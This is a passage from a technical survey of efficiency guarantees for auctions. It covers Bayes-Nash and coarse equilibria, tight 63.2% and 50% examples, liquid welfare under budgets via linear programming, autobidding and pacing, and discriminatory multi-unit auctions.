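The bound is weaker when the auctions are held one after another. If each bidder wants only one item, the sequence is (λ, μ + 1)-smooth, which guarantees 31.6% of the optimal welfare for first-price auctions. The extra 1 arises because a bidder may already have paid for other items before her target comes up, and these payments add a second revenue term.

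### When a bidder doesn't know her target

With private values, a bidder may not know which item she should bid on. Suppose Alice values a lamp at 10 and a rug at 8. Bob values one of the two items at 10 and the other at 3, and only he knows which. If he prefers the lamp, the best allocation gives Alice the rug, for a total of 18. If he prefers the rug, it gives her the lamp, for a total of 20. Alice can't carry out the deviation in the proof, because her target depends on Bob's values.

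To solve this, Alice again draws imaginary values for Bob. She works out the best allocation for those values and her own, then bids for the item she receives in it. The imaginary values will sometimes lead her to bid for the item that Bob wants more, but the proof shows that these mistakes do not weaken the bound on average.

Let w_−i be the imaginary values and b the equilibrium bids. Bidder i cannot gain from the deviation, so

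E[u_i(s(v); v_i)] ≥ E[u_i(b*_i(v_i, w_−i), b_−i; v_i)].

Her real value and the imaginary ones together form a complete list of values with the correct distribution. If values are independent, this list has no connection to her rivals' actual bids. The right side is therefore the same as if we drew a list of values w and, separately, a list of bids b, and let bidder i deviate as the proof prescribes for w. The smoothness inequality holds for every list of values combined with every list of bids, including bids that come from quite different values. Summing over bidders gives

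Σ_i E[u_i(s(v); v_i)] ≥ λ·E[Opt(w)] − μ·E[R(b)],

and Opt(w) has the same average as Opt(v). Adding the revenue completes the proof as before, so the 63.2% guarantee holds at every Bayes-Nash equilibrium with independent XOS valuations.

If values are correlated, a bidder could still draw her rivals' imaginary values conditional on her own. But their actual bids would also be correlated with her value, so each bidder's inequality would average over a different distribution of bids. Each item's price still enters the sum once, at its average given the value of the bidder pursuing it. If items tend to be expensive for the bidders who should have them, these prices can add up to more than the revenue.

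*Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (Feldman, Fu and colleagues, 2012) adapts an example by Bhawalkar and Roughgarden to show how much correlation between bidders' values can reduce efficiency, even when every bidder is unit-demand. Each of n buyers has a value of 1 for getting any one of √n + 1 items. One of these is her reserve item, which only she and a pair of twins want. The other √n items are usually the same for all buyers, so the efficient allocation gives almost every buyer her reserve item. The twins value it at n^(−1/6) and bid exactly that.

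With probability n^(−1/6), however, the twins have no value for the item, and each buyer faces no competition for her √n other items. A buyer can't tell which case she is in or which of her items is the reserve. If she bids enough to beat the twins on many items, she will win and pay for all of them in the rare case.

With a million buyers, the twins' value is 0.1 and the rare case has probability 10%. Each high bid then costs a buyer at least 0.01 on average, so she can afford high bids on at most 100 of her 1,001 items. She wins her reserve item less than 10% of the time in the usual case, and welfare is at most about 28% of the optimum in every Bayes-Nash equilibrium. The loss grows slowly but without limit as the number of buyers increases.

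### An equilibrium that approaches 63%

The oldest example of an inefficient equilibrium in simultaneous first-price auctions is in *An Example of a Multi-Object Auction Game* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Weber, 1979), published two decades before the price of anarchy was introduced. Each bidder values every item at 1, wants only one item, and may bid on only one.

With two bidders and two items, each picks an item at random and draws a bid from the distribution F(x) = x/(1 − x) on [0, 1/2]. A bidder who bids x wins for certain if her rival chose the other item, and with probability F(x) if they chose the same one. Her chance of winning is

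½ + ½·x/(1 − x) = 1/(2(1 − x)),

and multiplying by her profit of 1 − x gives 1/2 for every bid in the range. Higher bids earn less, so this is a mixed Nash equilibrium. Half of the time the bidders choose different items and welfare is 2. Otherwise they choose the same item and welfare is 1. The average is 3/2 out of a possible 2.

The same auction has pure equilibria in which the bidders bid 0 on different items. These are efficient, as Bikhchandani's result implies. The loss comes only from the bidders' failure to coordinate, and it grows with the size of the market. With n bidders and n items, the probability that nobody bids on a given item is (1 − 1/n)^n.

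| Bidders and items | Items that nobody bids on | Share of optimal welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 29.6% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 65.1% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 63.4% |
| Limit | 36.8% | 63.2% |

In the limit, the highest rival bid on a bidder's chosen item has the distribution (1/e)/(1 − x), the same worst case as in the single-item examples. Those examples needed a mediator or correlated values to produce this distribution, but here it arises from bidders who act independently and know all the values.

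The example depends on the rule that each person may bid on only one item. Without it, Alice could bid a penny on both items and always win the one Bob ignores. *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* removes the rule with a construction that makes such hedging useless. In its smallest version, four items are arranged in a two-by-two grid. Alice wants one item from each column and Bob wants one from each row, with each of these items worth 1. Alice picks a row at random and bids the same amount, drawn from F, on both of its items. Bob does the same with a column.

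Their choices always overlap in one square and leave one square without a positive bid. The item in the square without a positive bid goes to a third bidder who has no use for it, so welfare is 3. Welfare would be 4 if Alice received one diagonal and Bob the other.

Alice gains nothing from bidding on a second item in the same column. Bob bids the same amount, possibly 0, on both items in a column, so whenever her lower bid wins, her higher bid wins too, and she pays for an item she doesn't need. With n bidders on an n-dimensional board, the share of the optimal welfare is again 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which approaches 63.2% as n grows. The 63.2% bound is therefore exact for XOS bidders, even when values are known and bidders randomize independently.

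*Tight Bounds* also proves that mixed equilibria are fully efficient if values are known and each bidder's valuation is additive. Such bidders don't care about combinations of items, so every item is a separate auction. Kroll and colleagues show that the efficiency loss with additive bidders can still be almost 37% at a mixed equilibrium, even without budgets, if each bidder must scale all her values by a single multiplier. This rule, which *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) also studies, resembles how advertising software paces its spending.

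### Subadditive bidders

Some subadditive valuations are not XOS. Suppose a bidder values any one of three items at 1, any two together at 1, and all three at 2. If this valuation were XOS, we could assign each item a number so that the three numbers total 2 and no pair totals more than 1. But if no pair totals more than 1, all three total at most 1.5.

The composition proof can still use the list with 0.5 for each item, but it then counts only three quarters of the bidder's value. With m items, the proof can undercount her value by a factor of order log m. For 100 items, the smoothness guarantee for first-price auctions drops to about 12% of the optimal welfare.

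Feldman, Fu and colleagues prove a guarantee of 50% without the lists. A subadditive bidder may have no natural bids on individual items that represent what a bundle is worth to her, so they have her imitate her rivals' bids. Let T be the bundle she is pursuing and p the random list of the highest rival bid on each of its items. She draws a list b from the distribution of p, independently of the actual p, and bids b on the items in T and 0 on the rest.

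Since b and p have the same distribution, exchanging them changes nothing on average. Any item that she loses when she bids b against p, she would win by bidding p against b (we can settle ties with tiny increases in her bids). The two bundles she would win therefore cover T, and by subadditivity their values add up to at least v_i(T). On average, each is worth at least half of that. She pays at most the total of b, whose average equals the average total of p, so

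E[u_i] ≥ ½·v_i(T) − E[Σ_{j in T} p_j].

The rest of the proof is the same as before, including the use of imaginary rivals if values are private and independent. Unlike a bid of half one's value, this bid depends on how the rivals bid in the equilibrium. The proof therefore needs a separate deviation for each equilibrium, which the original smoothness definition does not allow.

The 50% bound is exact. In an example from *Tight Bounds*, Bob values the complete set of m items at 2 and any incomplete set at 1, while Alice wants a single item, which she values at 1/√m. With 100 items, her value is 0.1. She picks one item at random and bids at most 0.01 on it. Bob doesn't know which item she chose, so he would have to bid 0.01 on all 100 to secure the complete set. That would cost him 1, the same as the value he gains by completing it.

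In equilibrium, he bids 0 on everything at least 90% of the time and loses one item to Alice. Welfare is 1.1 when this happens, so average welfare is at most 1.19, while the optimum is 2. With 10,000 items, average welfare is at most 51% of the optimum.

In the worst case, first-price and all-pay auctions both achieve exactly 50% of the optimal welfare for subadditive bidders, so first-price auctions do not have the advantage here that smoothness suggests they have for XOS bidders.

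For second-price auctions, Feldman, Fu and colleagues prove that expected welfare at equilibrium is at least 25% of the optimum when bidders don't overbid. A bidder's sampled bids might break that rule, so the proof takes a largest set of items whose sampled bids total at least the bidder's value for the set, and sets those bids to 0. The remaining bids on any bundle then total no more than the bidder's value for it. The rest of the proof follows the last section's argument and gives E[SW] ≥ ½·E[Opt] − E[SW], which rearranges to the 25% bound.

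Their worst example achieves 48.5%, so a wide gap remains. The example works only if bidders are forbidden to overbid even when they deviate. Each bidder earns 0.97 in equilibrium and could earn 1.03 by bidding 0.85 on each of three items, but the rule forbids this because her winning bids would total 2.55 for a bundle worth 2. The bound of 1/2 by Kroll and colleagues applies when bidders can deviate freely, but it assumes known values.

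*Simultaneous Auctions are Approximately Revenue-Optimal for Subadditive Bidders* (2023) shows that simultaneous auctions with suitable entry fees or minimum prices also earn a constant share of the best achievable revenue, provided that the equilibrium leaves each bidder enough utility. Second-price auctions can fail this condition even at an equilibrium with high welfare and no overbidding.

### Complements

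The composition proof fails when items are worth more together than apart. Alice values the two adjacent seats from the last section at 1 as a pair and at nothing singly. A list that never overstates her value must assign 0 to each seat, so her value for the pair adds nothing to the bound.

Bidding is also risky for Alice, because she may win and pay for only one seat, which is no use to her. Bob values either seat at 0.75. Any pure equilibrium of the first-price auctions would be efficient and so give Alice both seats, but she would have to pay 0.75 for each, or 1.5 in total, to keep Bob from outbidding her. No pure equilibrium therefore exists, so Bikhchandani's result gives no efficiency guarantee here.

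Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues found examples with m items in which mixed equilibria of simultaneous first-price auctions achieve only about 1/√m of the optimum. The best guarantee listed in *Tight Bounds* is 1/m. For 100 items, the worst case is therefore between 1% and roughly 10% of the optimum.

Bidding on whole packages removes the risk of winning only half a pair. But accepting the compatible bids with the highest total can yield only 1/m of the optimum, as the example with 100 small bidders showed. The greedy square-root rule analysed by Hartline and colleagues improves this fraction to about 1/√m.

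### Limits for every simple auction

A different auction format might handle complements better, but testing formats one at a time might never end. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explain a method Roughgarden found in 2014 for ruling out all simple formats at once. An auction is simple here if the number of bids each bidder submits grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of items. This includes item-by-item auctions but excludes auctions with a bid on every bundle.

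Suppose each bidder knows only her own valuation, and the group wants to agree on a good allocation by exchanging messages. Suppose also that every approximate equilibrium of some simple auction achieves at least a share α of optimal welfare. Someone who knew all the valuations could write down an approximate equilibrium of that auction, and each bidder could check privately that her own strategy is close to a best response. If every bidder confirmed this, the price-of-anarchy bound would imply that the resulting allocation achieves at least a share α of optimal welfare.

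Every simple auction has an approximate equilibrium with a short description. If the auction guaranteed α, that description would be enough to certify a good allocation. Results in communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem together, show that no short certificate exists for some classes of valuations, so no simple auction can guarantee α for them.

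| Valuations | Guarantee of simultaneous first-price auctions | Most that any simple auction could guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Falling marginal values | 63.2% | 81.6% or less |
| XOS | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Subadditive | 50% | 50% |
| General | at least 1/m | no constant share |

By this standard, simultaneous first-price auctions are therefore the best simple format for both XOS and subadditive bidders. When items can be complements, any format with a good guarantee must be complicated.

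The limits apply to approximate equilibria, in which each bidder's strategy may be slightly worse than her best response. The exact equilibria of some simple auction could in principle do better, but those of first-price auctions do not, because the examples in *Tight Bounds* are exact equilibria.

For bidders with falling marginal values, Roughgarden's method cannot show that 1 − 1/e (about 63.2%) is the best possible guarantee, because Feige and Vondrák proved that such bidders can reach slightly more than that fraction of the optimum with a modest number of messages. A simple auction with a better guarantee may therefore exist, and Roughgarden and colleagues list the best achievable guarantee as an open question.

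## Improving the constant with a linear program when bidders have budgets

The bounds so far assume that bidders can pay whatever they bid. But advertisers usually set a budget for each campaign, and bidders for radio spectrum or government bonds also face spending limits. Budgets invalidate the smoothness proof in two places. Kroll and colleagues repair it with a small linear program, which minimizes a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Their bounds cover coarse correlated equilibria with known values.

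### What budgets change

Suppose Alice values an item at 100 but can spend only 20 on average. In the standard proof, she deviates to a random bid between 0 and 63.2. If her rivals bid 0, she always wins and pays 36.8 on average. She can't afford that, so the equilibrium condition doesn't rule out a gain from the deviation. If the top rival bid is 60, she pays only about 5 on average. Whether Alice can afford the deviation therefore depends on her rivals' bids.

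Social welfare is also the wrong measure of efficiency. Suppose Alice values the item at 1,000 and can spend 1 on average, while Bob values it at 10 and has no budget limit. Optimal welfare is 1,000, but if Bob bids close to 10, Alice can afford to win only about a tenth of the time. With a budget of 0.01, she could win only about a thousandth of the time, and expected welfare would be about 11. Shrinking her budget and raising her value further can make welfare an arbitrarily small share of the optimum.

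The usual replacement is liquid welfare, which Dobzinski and Paes Leme introduced in 2014. Each bidder counts for at most her budget B_i:

LW = Σ_i min{E[v_i(x_i)], B_i}.

Liquid welfare is the most that the seller could collect from the bidders. In the example, Alice counts for at most 1 and Bob for at most 10. The guarantee for budgets in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* compares ordinary welfare at equilibrium with optimal liquid welfare. Because ordinary welfare can be much larger than liquid welfare, that guarantee doesn't bound liquid welfare at equilibrium.

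Liquid welfare caps each bidder's expected value at their budget, so a lottery can achieve more than any fixed allocation. If ten bidders each value an item at 10 and have a budget of 1, giving it to one of them yields liquid welfare of 1. Giving each a 10% chance yields 10, because each bidder's expected value is 1. Equilibria can produce such lotteries, so the optimum has to include them too.

When budgets limit average spending, a pure Nash equilibrium may not remain an equilibrium once bidders can randomize. Suppose two bidders have values of 10 and 1, each has a budget of 1, both bid 1, and the weaker bidder wins the tie. This is an equilibrium if bidders can deviate only to fixed bids, because the stronger bidder can't afford a higher one. But if she bid 2 half of the time and 0 otherwise, she would spend 1 on average and earn 4.

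### Making a deviation affordable

Kroll and colleagues start with a deviation whose average payment is at most the expected value of the allocation it aims for. They call such a deviation conservative. Let V_i be bidder i's liquid value in the best allocation, and let

q = min{1, V_i / E[v_i(x*_i)]},

where x*_i is what she receives there. She plays the old deviation with probability q and otherwise opts out and pays nothing. Her average payment is at most q times the expected value of her target, which is V_i or less, and V_i never exceeds her budget.

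If the old deviation earned at least λ·E[v_i(x*_i)] − μ·C_i, where C_i is the average of the rival bids she has to beat, the new one earns at least

λ·V_i − q·μ·C_i ≥ λ·V_i − μ·C_i.

The smoothness inequality still holds with the same λ and μ, except that the liquid value replaces the value. Alice has a budget of 20 and is certain to win in the target allocation, so q is 0.2. She spends at most 7.4 on average and earns at least 12.6 minus the top rival bid. The argument uses only the average payment of the old deviation, so it works for any auction format with a conservative deviation.

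### The linear program

Fix a coarse correlated equilibrium and record four averages for each bidder:

- L_i, her liquid value at the equilibrium;
- P_i, her payment;
- W_i, her willingness to pay, which equals P_i when winners pay their bids;
- C_i, her charge, the rival bids that her target allocation would displace.

The equilibrium conditions and the auction's rules imply linear inequalities between these numbers:

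1. Nobody pays more than her budget or, on average, more than her winnings are worth, so P_i ≤ L_i. Payments never exceed willingness to pay, so P_i ≤ W_i. If bidders do not overbid on average, W_i ≤ L_i.
2. If a bidder's expected value reaches her budget, then L_i = B_i ≥ V_i.
3. If it doesn't, L_i is her full expected value, which is her utility plus her payment. She can't gain from the affordable deviation, so L_i ≥ λ·V_i − μ·C_i + P_i.
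4. In a first-price auction, the charges add up to at most the payments, ΣC_i ≤ ΣP_i, because no two bidders have the same target. In a second-price auction they add up to at most ΣW_i.

The linear program minimizes ΣL_i over all numbers that satisfy these inequalities. Every equilibrium gives numbers that satisfy them, so its liquid welfare is at least the minimum. By linear programming duality, multiplying the inequalities by suitable weights and adding them gives a lower bound on the minimum, so we don't have to solve the program separately for each market.

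### First-price auctions

For a first-price auction, dividing the third inequality by λ and adding everything up gives

Opt = ΣV_i ≤ Σ_at L_i + Σ_below (L_i − P_i)/λ + (μ/λ)·ΣP_i,

where "at" means the bidders who reach their budgets and "below" the rest. A bidder below her budget contributes at most max{1, μ}/λ times L_i to the right side. A bidder at her budget contributes at most (1 + μ/λ) times L_i, because we count her liquid value once for her own share of the optimum and her payment again for the charges. The result is

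Opt ≤ max{1/λ, μ/λ + 1}·LW.

Without budgets, the "+ 1" disappears and μ = 1 gives 63.2%, as before. With budgets, we substitute λ = μ(1 − e^(−1/μ)), which comes from random bids with density μ/(v − b).

| μ | Share guaranteed by the bidders below budget, λ | Share guaranteed by the bidders at budget, λ/(λ + μ) | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 28.9% | 49.1% | 28.9% |
| 0.5 | 43.2% | 46.4% | 43.2% |
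| 0.543 | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| 0.8 | 57.1% | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 38.7% | 38.7% |

The best μ makes the two shares equal, so 1/λ = μ/λ + 1, or λ + μ = 1. Writing y = 1/μ turns this into

y = 2 − e^(−y),

whose solution is y ≈ 1.841. Hence μ ≈ 0.543, and the guarantee is λ ≈ 0.457 (a ratio of 2.188). Keeping the old choice μ = 1 would have given only 38.7%.

The same constant holds for simultaneous first-price auctions with XOS bidders, as *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* had already proved by a different method.

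### An equilibrium that attains 45.7%

An example with one item shows that the bound is tight. Alice's value is enormous and her budget is 0.549. Bob's value is 1 and he has no budget limit. A mediator draws a price t that is at most x with probability 0.159/(1 − x), for x between 0 and 0.841, and both bidders bid t. Alice wins at every positive price, and Bob wins when t is 0.

Alice wins 84.1% of the time and pays 0.549 on average, exactly her budget. If she instead made a fixed bid b, she would win with probability 0.159/(1 − b) and pay b times that on average, so her chance of winning would exceed her average payment by 0.159 for any b. The same gap holds if she randomizes over bids, so on a budget of 0.549 she could win at most 70.8% of the time, and she prefers to follow the mediator. Bob earns 0.159, and he would earn the same with any fixed bid up to 0.841.

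Liquid welfare is 0.708, with 0.549 from Alice and 0.159 from Bob. Alice's value is so large that a tiny chance of winning brings her liquid value up to her full budget. The best allocation gives her that chance and otherwise gives the item to Bob, for a total of almost 1.549. The ratio of 0.708 to 1.549 is 45.7%. Kroll and colleagues report that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol produced the initial version of this construction, which they then checked and rewrote.

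### Formats in which budgets matter less, or more

For simultaneous second-price auctions, the program gives Opt ≤ (μ/λ + max{1/λ, 1})·LW. With λ and μ equal to 1 up to an arbitrarily small error, the bound is 2·LW, the same as without budgets. The bidders below their budgets already limit the guarantee to one half, so the bidders at their budgets don't lower it further.

All-pay auctions can lose more welfare. Suppose Alice again has an enormous value, now with a budget of 1/2, and Bob has a value of 1. Alice bids uniformly between 0 and 1, so Bob's expected profit is zero for any bid in that range. He almost always bids 0, and otherwise bids uniformly over the same range, just often enough to make Alice indifferent among her bids. Alice wins nearly always, but her budget limits her contribution to welfare to 1/2, while the best allocation achieves almost 3/2.

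| Simultaneous auctions | Valuations | Without budgets | With budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | XOS | 63.2% | 45.7% |
| First-price | Subadditive | 50% | between 33.3% and 45.7% |
| All-pay | Subadditive | 50% | 33.3% |
| Second-price, no overbidding on average | Monotone | 50% | 50% |

### Ranked advertising slots

Search engines show several advertisements for one query, and higher slots get more clicks. In a generalized second-price auction, each advertiser submits a single per-click bid. The slots go to advertisers in order of their bids, and each winner pays the next-highest bid for every click.

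Bidding one's value is no longer a dominant strategy. Suppose the top slot gets 1 click and the second 0.9, an advertiser values a click at 1, and her rivals bid 0.99 and 0. If she bids 1, she wins the top slot and earns 0.01. If she bids 0.5, she gets the second slot for free and earns 0.9.

Kroll and colleagues therefore choose the deviation by slot. A bidder whose target is the top slot bids her value per click. A bidder whose target is a lower slot uses the random first-price bid, which costs her no more here than it would in a first-price auction. Both the willingness to pay and the revenue help to cover the charges, because the bid of the advertiser in slot 2 is also the price per click that the advertiser in slot 1 pays. The program then gives a ratio of at most

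1 + max{1, μ·e^(−1/μ)}/λ without budgets, and 1 + max{1, μ}/λ with them.

The best choice without budgets is μ ≈ 1.763, which gives a ratio of 2.310 (43.3%), and the best choice with budgets is μ = 1, which gives a ratio of 2.582 (38.7%).

Both bounds are tight if bidders only have to avoid overbidding on average. In the example without budgets, suppose the top slot gets 10 clicks and many other slots get 1 each. One advertiser values a click at about 6.7, and 101 others value it at 1. In each round the mediator picks one of the 101 at random, who bids 6.7 and takes the top slot at a price of 0.43 per click. Each of them is picked only once in 101 rounds on average, and in the other rounds she bids less than her winnings are worth, so she does not overbid on average. The efficiency approaches 43.3% as the numbers grow.

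This example is impossible if advertisers never bid above their value per click. Caragiannis and colleagues proved the 43.3% guarantee under that stricter assumption in 2015, but the worst known example under it is a pure equilibrium that achieves 79.4% (a ratio of 1.259). The true worst case over coarse equilibria could be anywhere between these two figures. Voudouris showed in 2019 that the worst case for pure equilibria with budgets is exactly 50%, and the same is true if winners pay their own bids.

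### Earlier uses of duality

Price-of-anarchy proofs used linear programs well before this, but with different variables. In Nadav and Roughgarden (2010), the variables are the probabilities of the outcomes at equilibrium, and the dual yields the smoothness constants λ and μ. Kulkarni and Mirrokni, and later Nguyen Kim Thang, wrote the problem of finding the best allocation as a program and recovered smoothness inequalities from its dual. For congestion games, Bilò treated the parameters of the players' payoffs as the variables, which helps to construct worst-case examples.

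In all of these, players can always carry out every deviation, so none of them can account for budgets. A program over outcomes also needs a variable for every combination of bids, while Kroll and colleagues' program has four variables per bidder.

In *Efficiency of Proportional Mechanisms in Online Auto-Bidding Advertising*, Nguyen (2026) has since applied duality to constrained bidders in a market for a divisible good, where each bidder receives a share proportional to her bid. Nguyen shows that liquid welfare at pure equilibria is at least half the optimum, and that this bound is tight. With a different payment rule, the loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of bidders. Kroll and colleagues point out that Nguyen's duality method relies on smooth, concave payoffs and does not directly extend to auctions of indivisible items.

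### Automated bidders with a return target

Many advertisers hand their bidding to software and give it a target for the return on their spending. A common instruction is to win as much value as possible while paying, on average, no more than the winnings are worth. Such a bidder, called a value maximizer, doesn't mind paying more as long as she meets the target, so her utility is not value minus payment. For a bidder with both a budget and a return target, *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024) defines liquid welfare as the smaller of her budget and her value divided by the required return.

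Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothness Meets Autobidding*, extend smoothness to these bidders. For value maximizers in a first-price auction the proof is short. Let the bidder with the highest value v deviate to a uniform bid between 0 and v. Against a top rival bid of r she wins with probability (v − r)/v, so she expects to win value of v − r. Summing over items gives

LW ≥ Opt − R,

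where R is the revenue. The return targets imply R ≤ LW, so liquid welfare is at least half the optimum.

If some bidders maximize value and others maximize utility, the guarantee falls to 45.7%. Let S_0 be the value that the value maximizers win, R_0 their payments, O_0 their part of the optimum, and Q_0 the revenue from the items in that part. Write S_1, R_1, O_1 and Q_1 for the utility maximizers. The deviations and the return targets give

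S_0 ≥ O_0 − Q_0, S_0 ≥ R_0, and S_1 − R_1 ≥ 0.457·O_1 − 0.543·Q_1.

If we multiply the first inequality by 0.457 and the second by 0.543, then add both to the third, we find that total liquid welfare is at least 0.457·(O_0 + O_1) + 0.543·R_0 + R_1 − 0.457·Q_0 − 0.543·Q_1. The R and Q terms together are never negative because Q_0 + Q_1 is at most R_0 + R_1, so total liquid welfare is at least 0.457·(O_0 + O_1). The constant matches the one for budgets because the same equation, λ + μ = 1, determines both.

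Earlier work had found the 50% bound for value maximizers and the 45.7% bound for mixed populations, but only for Nash equilibria and additive bidders. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues cover coarse equilibria and XOS valuations. They also allow bidders between value and utility maximizers, who maximize value minus σ times their payment. The guarantee stays at 50% if every bidder's σ is at most 0.79. If every σ is at least some s ≥ 0.741, the guarantee is s(1 − e^(−1/s)), which rises from 55% at s = 0.741 to 63.2% at s = 1.

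Minimum prices also improve the guarantee if the seller can predict values. Suppose every item's minimum price is at least a share η of the highest value for it, and every item sells. For additive bidders, the guarantee is then 1 − (1 − η)/e if they are all utility maximizers and 1/(2 − η) if they are all value maximizers. For η = 0.5 these are 81.6% and 66.7%, and both formulas are tight.

### One multiplier for all bids

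Bidding software often multiplies all of an advertiser's values by one number, a practice called pacing. This links the advertiser's bids across items, so a mixed equilibrium can lose welfare even when bidders are additive.

Suppose there are ten items and Alice values each at 1. Bob and Carol both value item j at j/(4 + j) for the first six items (0.2, 0.33, 0.43, 0.5, 0.56 and 0.6) and value the other four at 0. Bob and Carol bid their full values, and Bob wins the ties between them. Alice uses a multiplier of 0 and gets the last four items for free.

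To win item 1 as well, Alice would have to bid 0.2 on every item, including the four she now gets for free. She would then win five items at a profit of 0.8 each, which again totals 4. With a multiplier of 0.6, she would win all ten at a profit of 0.4 each, which is also 4. She therefore has no reason to change her bids, and welfare is 6.62 out of 10. Kroll and colleagues show that the welfare share falls to 63.2% in larger versions of the example, and to 45.7% if one bidder has a budget.

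*Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* proves that, without budgets, 63.2% is also the worst case for the best pure equilibrium, so helping bidders coordinate would not raise the guarantee. A pure equilibrium may not exist even with two bidders and two items. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, but it becomes tractable if the number of bidders or items is fixed.

Pacing affects value maximizers differently. Kroll and colleagues report that earlier work showed every Nash equilibrium between pacing value maximizers is efficient without budgets, but that with budgets the efficiency loss can grow in proportion to the number of bidders.

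Learning software can also pace bids as a budget runs down over a sequence of auctions. *Liquid Welfare Guarantees for No-Regret Learning in Sequential Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris and Tardos, 2025) compares each buyer's utility with what she would have gotten by using the best single multiplier throughout. If every buyer's utility is within a factor γ ≥ 1 of that benchmark and values are additive, the ratio of optimal to achieved liquid welfare in first-price auctions is at most γ + 1/2 + O(1/γ). Sequential second-price auctions have no such guarantee.

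Efficiency also depends on which settings a platform offers. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (2024) studies advertisers who choose strategically what to tell their bidding software. If they can declare a budget, every pure equilibrium achieves at least half the optimal liquid welfare, and mixed and Bayes-Nash equilibria achieve at least a quarter. If they can state only a value per click or a return target, the welfare loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers.

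## Bounding auctions of identical units

Governments sell bonds and carbon emission allowances in batches of identical units, and one buyer may want many of them. Suppose a seller has k units, and let v_i(x) be the value of x units to bidder i. The bidder's valuation is concave if each extra unit adds no more value than the one before. For example, a bidder who values one unit at 100, two at 180 and three at 240 has marginal values of 100, 80 and 60.

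### Two payment rules and two ways to bid

In both auctions here, the k highest bids win one unit each. In a discriminatory auction, bidders pay their winning bids. In a uniform price auction, winners pay the highest losing bid for each unit. When k is 1, the discriminatory auction is a first-price auction and the uniform price auction is a second-price auction.

Sellers also choose how buyers express their demand. Under standard bidding, a bidder submits a list of k bids, one per unit, none higher than the one before. Under uniform bidding, she names one price per unit and the largest quantity she would take at that price. Uniform bidding works with either payment rule, and De Keijzer and colleagues describe it as more popular in practice, but it represents demand less precisely. If the bidder above bids 80 for each of three units, she understates her value for the first and overstates it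 for the third.

### The discriminatory auction

Every pure equilibrium of a discriminatory auction is efficient. All winning bids equal the highest losing bid, d, because a winner who bid more could lower her bid slightly and still win. No winner gains by giving up her last ℓ units, so they are worth at least ℓ·d to her. No bidder gains by buying ℓ more units, so those units would be worth at most ℓ·d to that bidder. Moving units between bidders therefore cannot raise welfare. The argument holds for all valuations and both bidding interfaces.

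When bids vary, a bidder can use the same random first-price bid for several units. Suppose Alice receives x units in the best allocation, and let w = v(x)/x be her average value per unit. She draws one price as she would for a single item worth w, and bids it on each of x units.

Let β_1 ≤ … ≤ β_k be the k highest rival bids, starting with the lowest. Alice wins at least j units if her bid exceeds β_j, because she then displaces the j weakest rival bids. So β_1 acts as the price of her first unit, β_2 as the price of her second, and so on. Each unit is like a separate first-price auction for an item worth w, in which the random bid earns at least (1 − 1/e)·w − β_j. Adding up the x units gives

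E[u] ≥ (1 − 1/e)·v(x) − (β_1 + … + β_x).

Concavity lets us count every unit at w, since her first j units are worth at least j·w.

Suppose the bidder with marginal values of 100, 80 and 60 faces rival bids of 10, 20 and 40. She draws a price between 0 and 50.6 and bids it on all three units. The inequality guarantees her an average profit of at least 151.7 − 70 = 81.7. Her actual average profit is about 93, because she sometimes wins only the first unit or the first two, which are worth more than 80 each on average.

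To sum over bidders, we need the charges β_1 + … + β_x to total no more than the revenue. This holds because each bidder's charge consists of the lowest rival bids, and the targets add up to at most k units. For example, if the winning bids are 10, 20 and 40 and the targets are one unit and two units, the charges are at most 10 and 30, while revenue is 70. The auction is therefore (1 − 1/e, 1)-smooth, so it achieves at least 63.2% of optimal welfare at coarse correlated equilibria with known values and at Bayes-Nash equilibria with independent values. The bound holds under both interfaces because the deviation consists of one price and one quantity, and it is twice the best earlier guarantee.

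The bound is exact for coarse correlated equilibria, because the 63% example for a single item is also a discriminatory auction with one unit. For narrower equilibrium concepts, the worst case may be better. With one unit, Bayes-Nash equilibria with independent values can be as low as 86.5% efficient. For mixed equilibria with known values, de Keijzer and colleagues report an example by Christodoulou and colleagues, with two bidders and three units, in which an equilibrium is about 90% efficient.

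They also show that no other deviation improves the 63.2% bound. Suppose Alice values each of 100 units at 1, and her rival's bids force her to bid 1 − 36.8/n per unit to win n units, for any n above 36.8. She then earns 36.8 whichever such n she chooses. The rival's bids total about 26.4, so her profit plus those bids comes to only 63.2. The prices follow the worst-case distribution from the single-item auction, but they vary across units instead of across draws.

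**Subadditive valuations.** The random bid guarantees less when values are only subadditive. Suppose nine units or fewer are worth 1 to a bidder and ten are worth 2. If she bids for ten units at close to 0.2 each, she may win nine and pay almost 1.8 for something worth 1. To be safe, she has to treat each unit as worth 1/9, so ten units count as only 1.11 instead of 2. In general this precaution loses at most half of the value, so the guarantee is 31.6%. Under standard bidding she can instead imitate a random draw of her rivals' x lowest winning bids, as in simultaneous auctions, which raises the guarantee to 50%. Christodoulou and colleagues found a matching example. Under uniform bidding she names only one price, so she cannot copy a list of different bids, and the guarantee remains 31.6%.

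### Demand reduction

In a uniform price auction, a bidder's bid on a later unit can set the price of the units she already wins. Suppose a seller has two units. Alice values each at 1, and Bob values one unit at 1/2 and a second at 0. If both bid their values, Alice wins both units at a price of 1/2 each, set by Bob's bid, and earns 2 − 1 = 1.

Now suppose Alice bids 1 on one unit and nothing on the other. She and Bob win one unit each, and the price is 0 because there is no positive losing bid. Alice again earns 1, so she gains nothing by bidding for both units, and Bob gets his unit for free. This is an equilibrium with welfare of 1.5 out of a possible 2. If Bob's value is 0.6 instead, Alice strictly prefers winning one unit, because winning both would earn her only 2 − 1.2 = 0.8.

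Economists call this demand reduction. Vickrey's auction for several units avoids it by charging each winner the rival bids she displaces. Alice would then pay 1/2 in total for both units and earn 1.5, so she would have no reason to reduce her demand.

### From 63% to 32% and back to 46%

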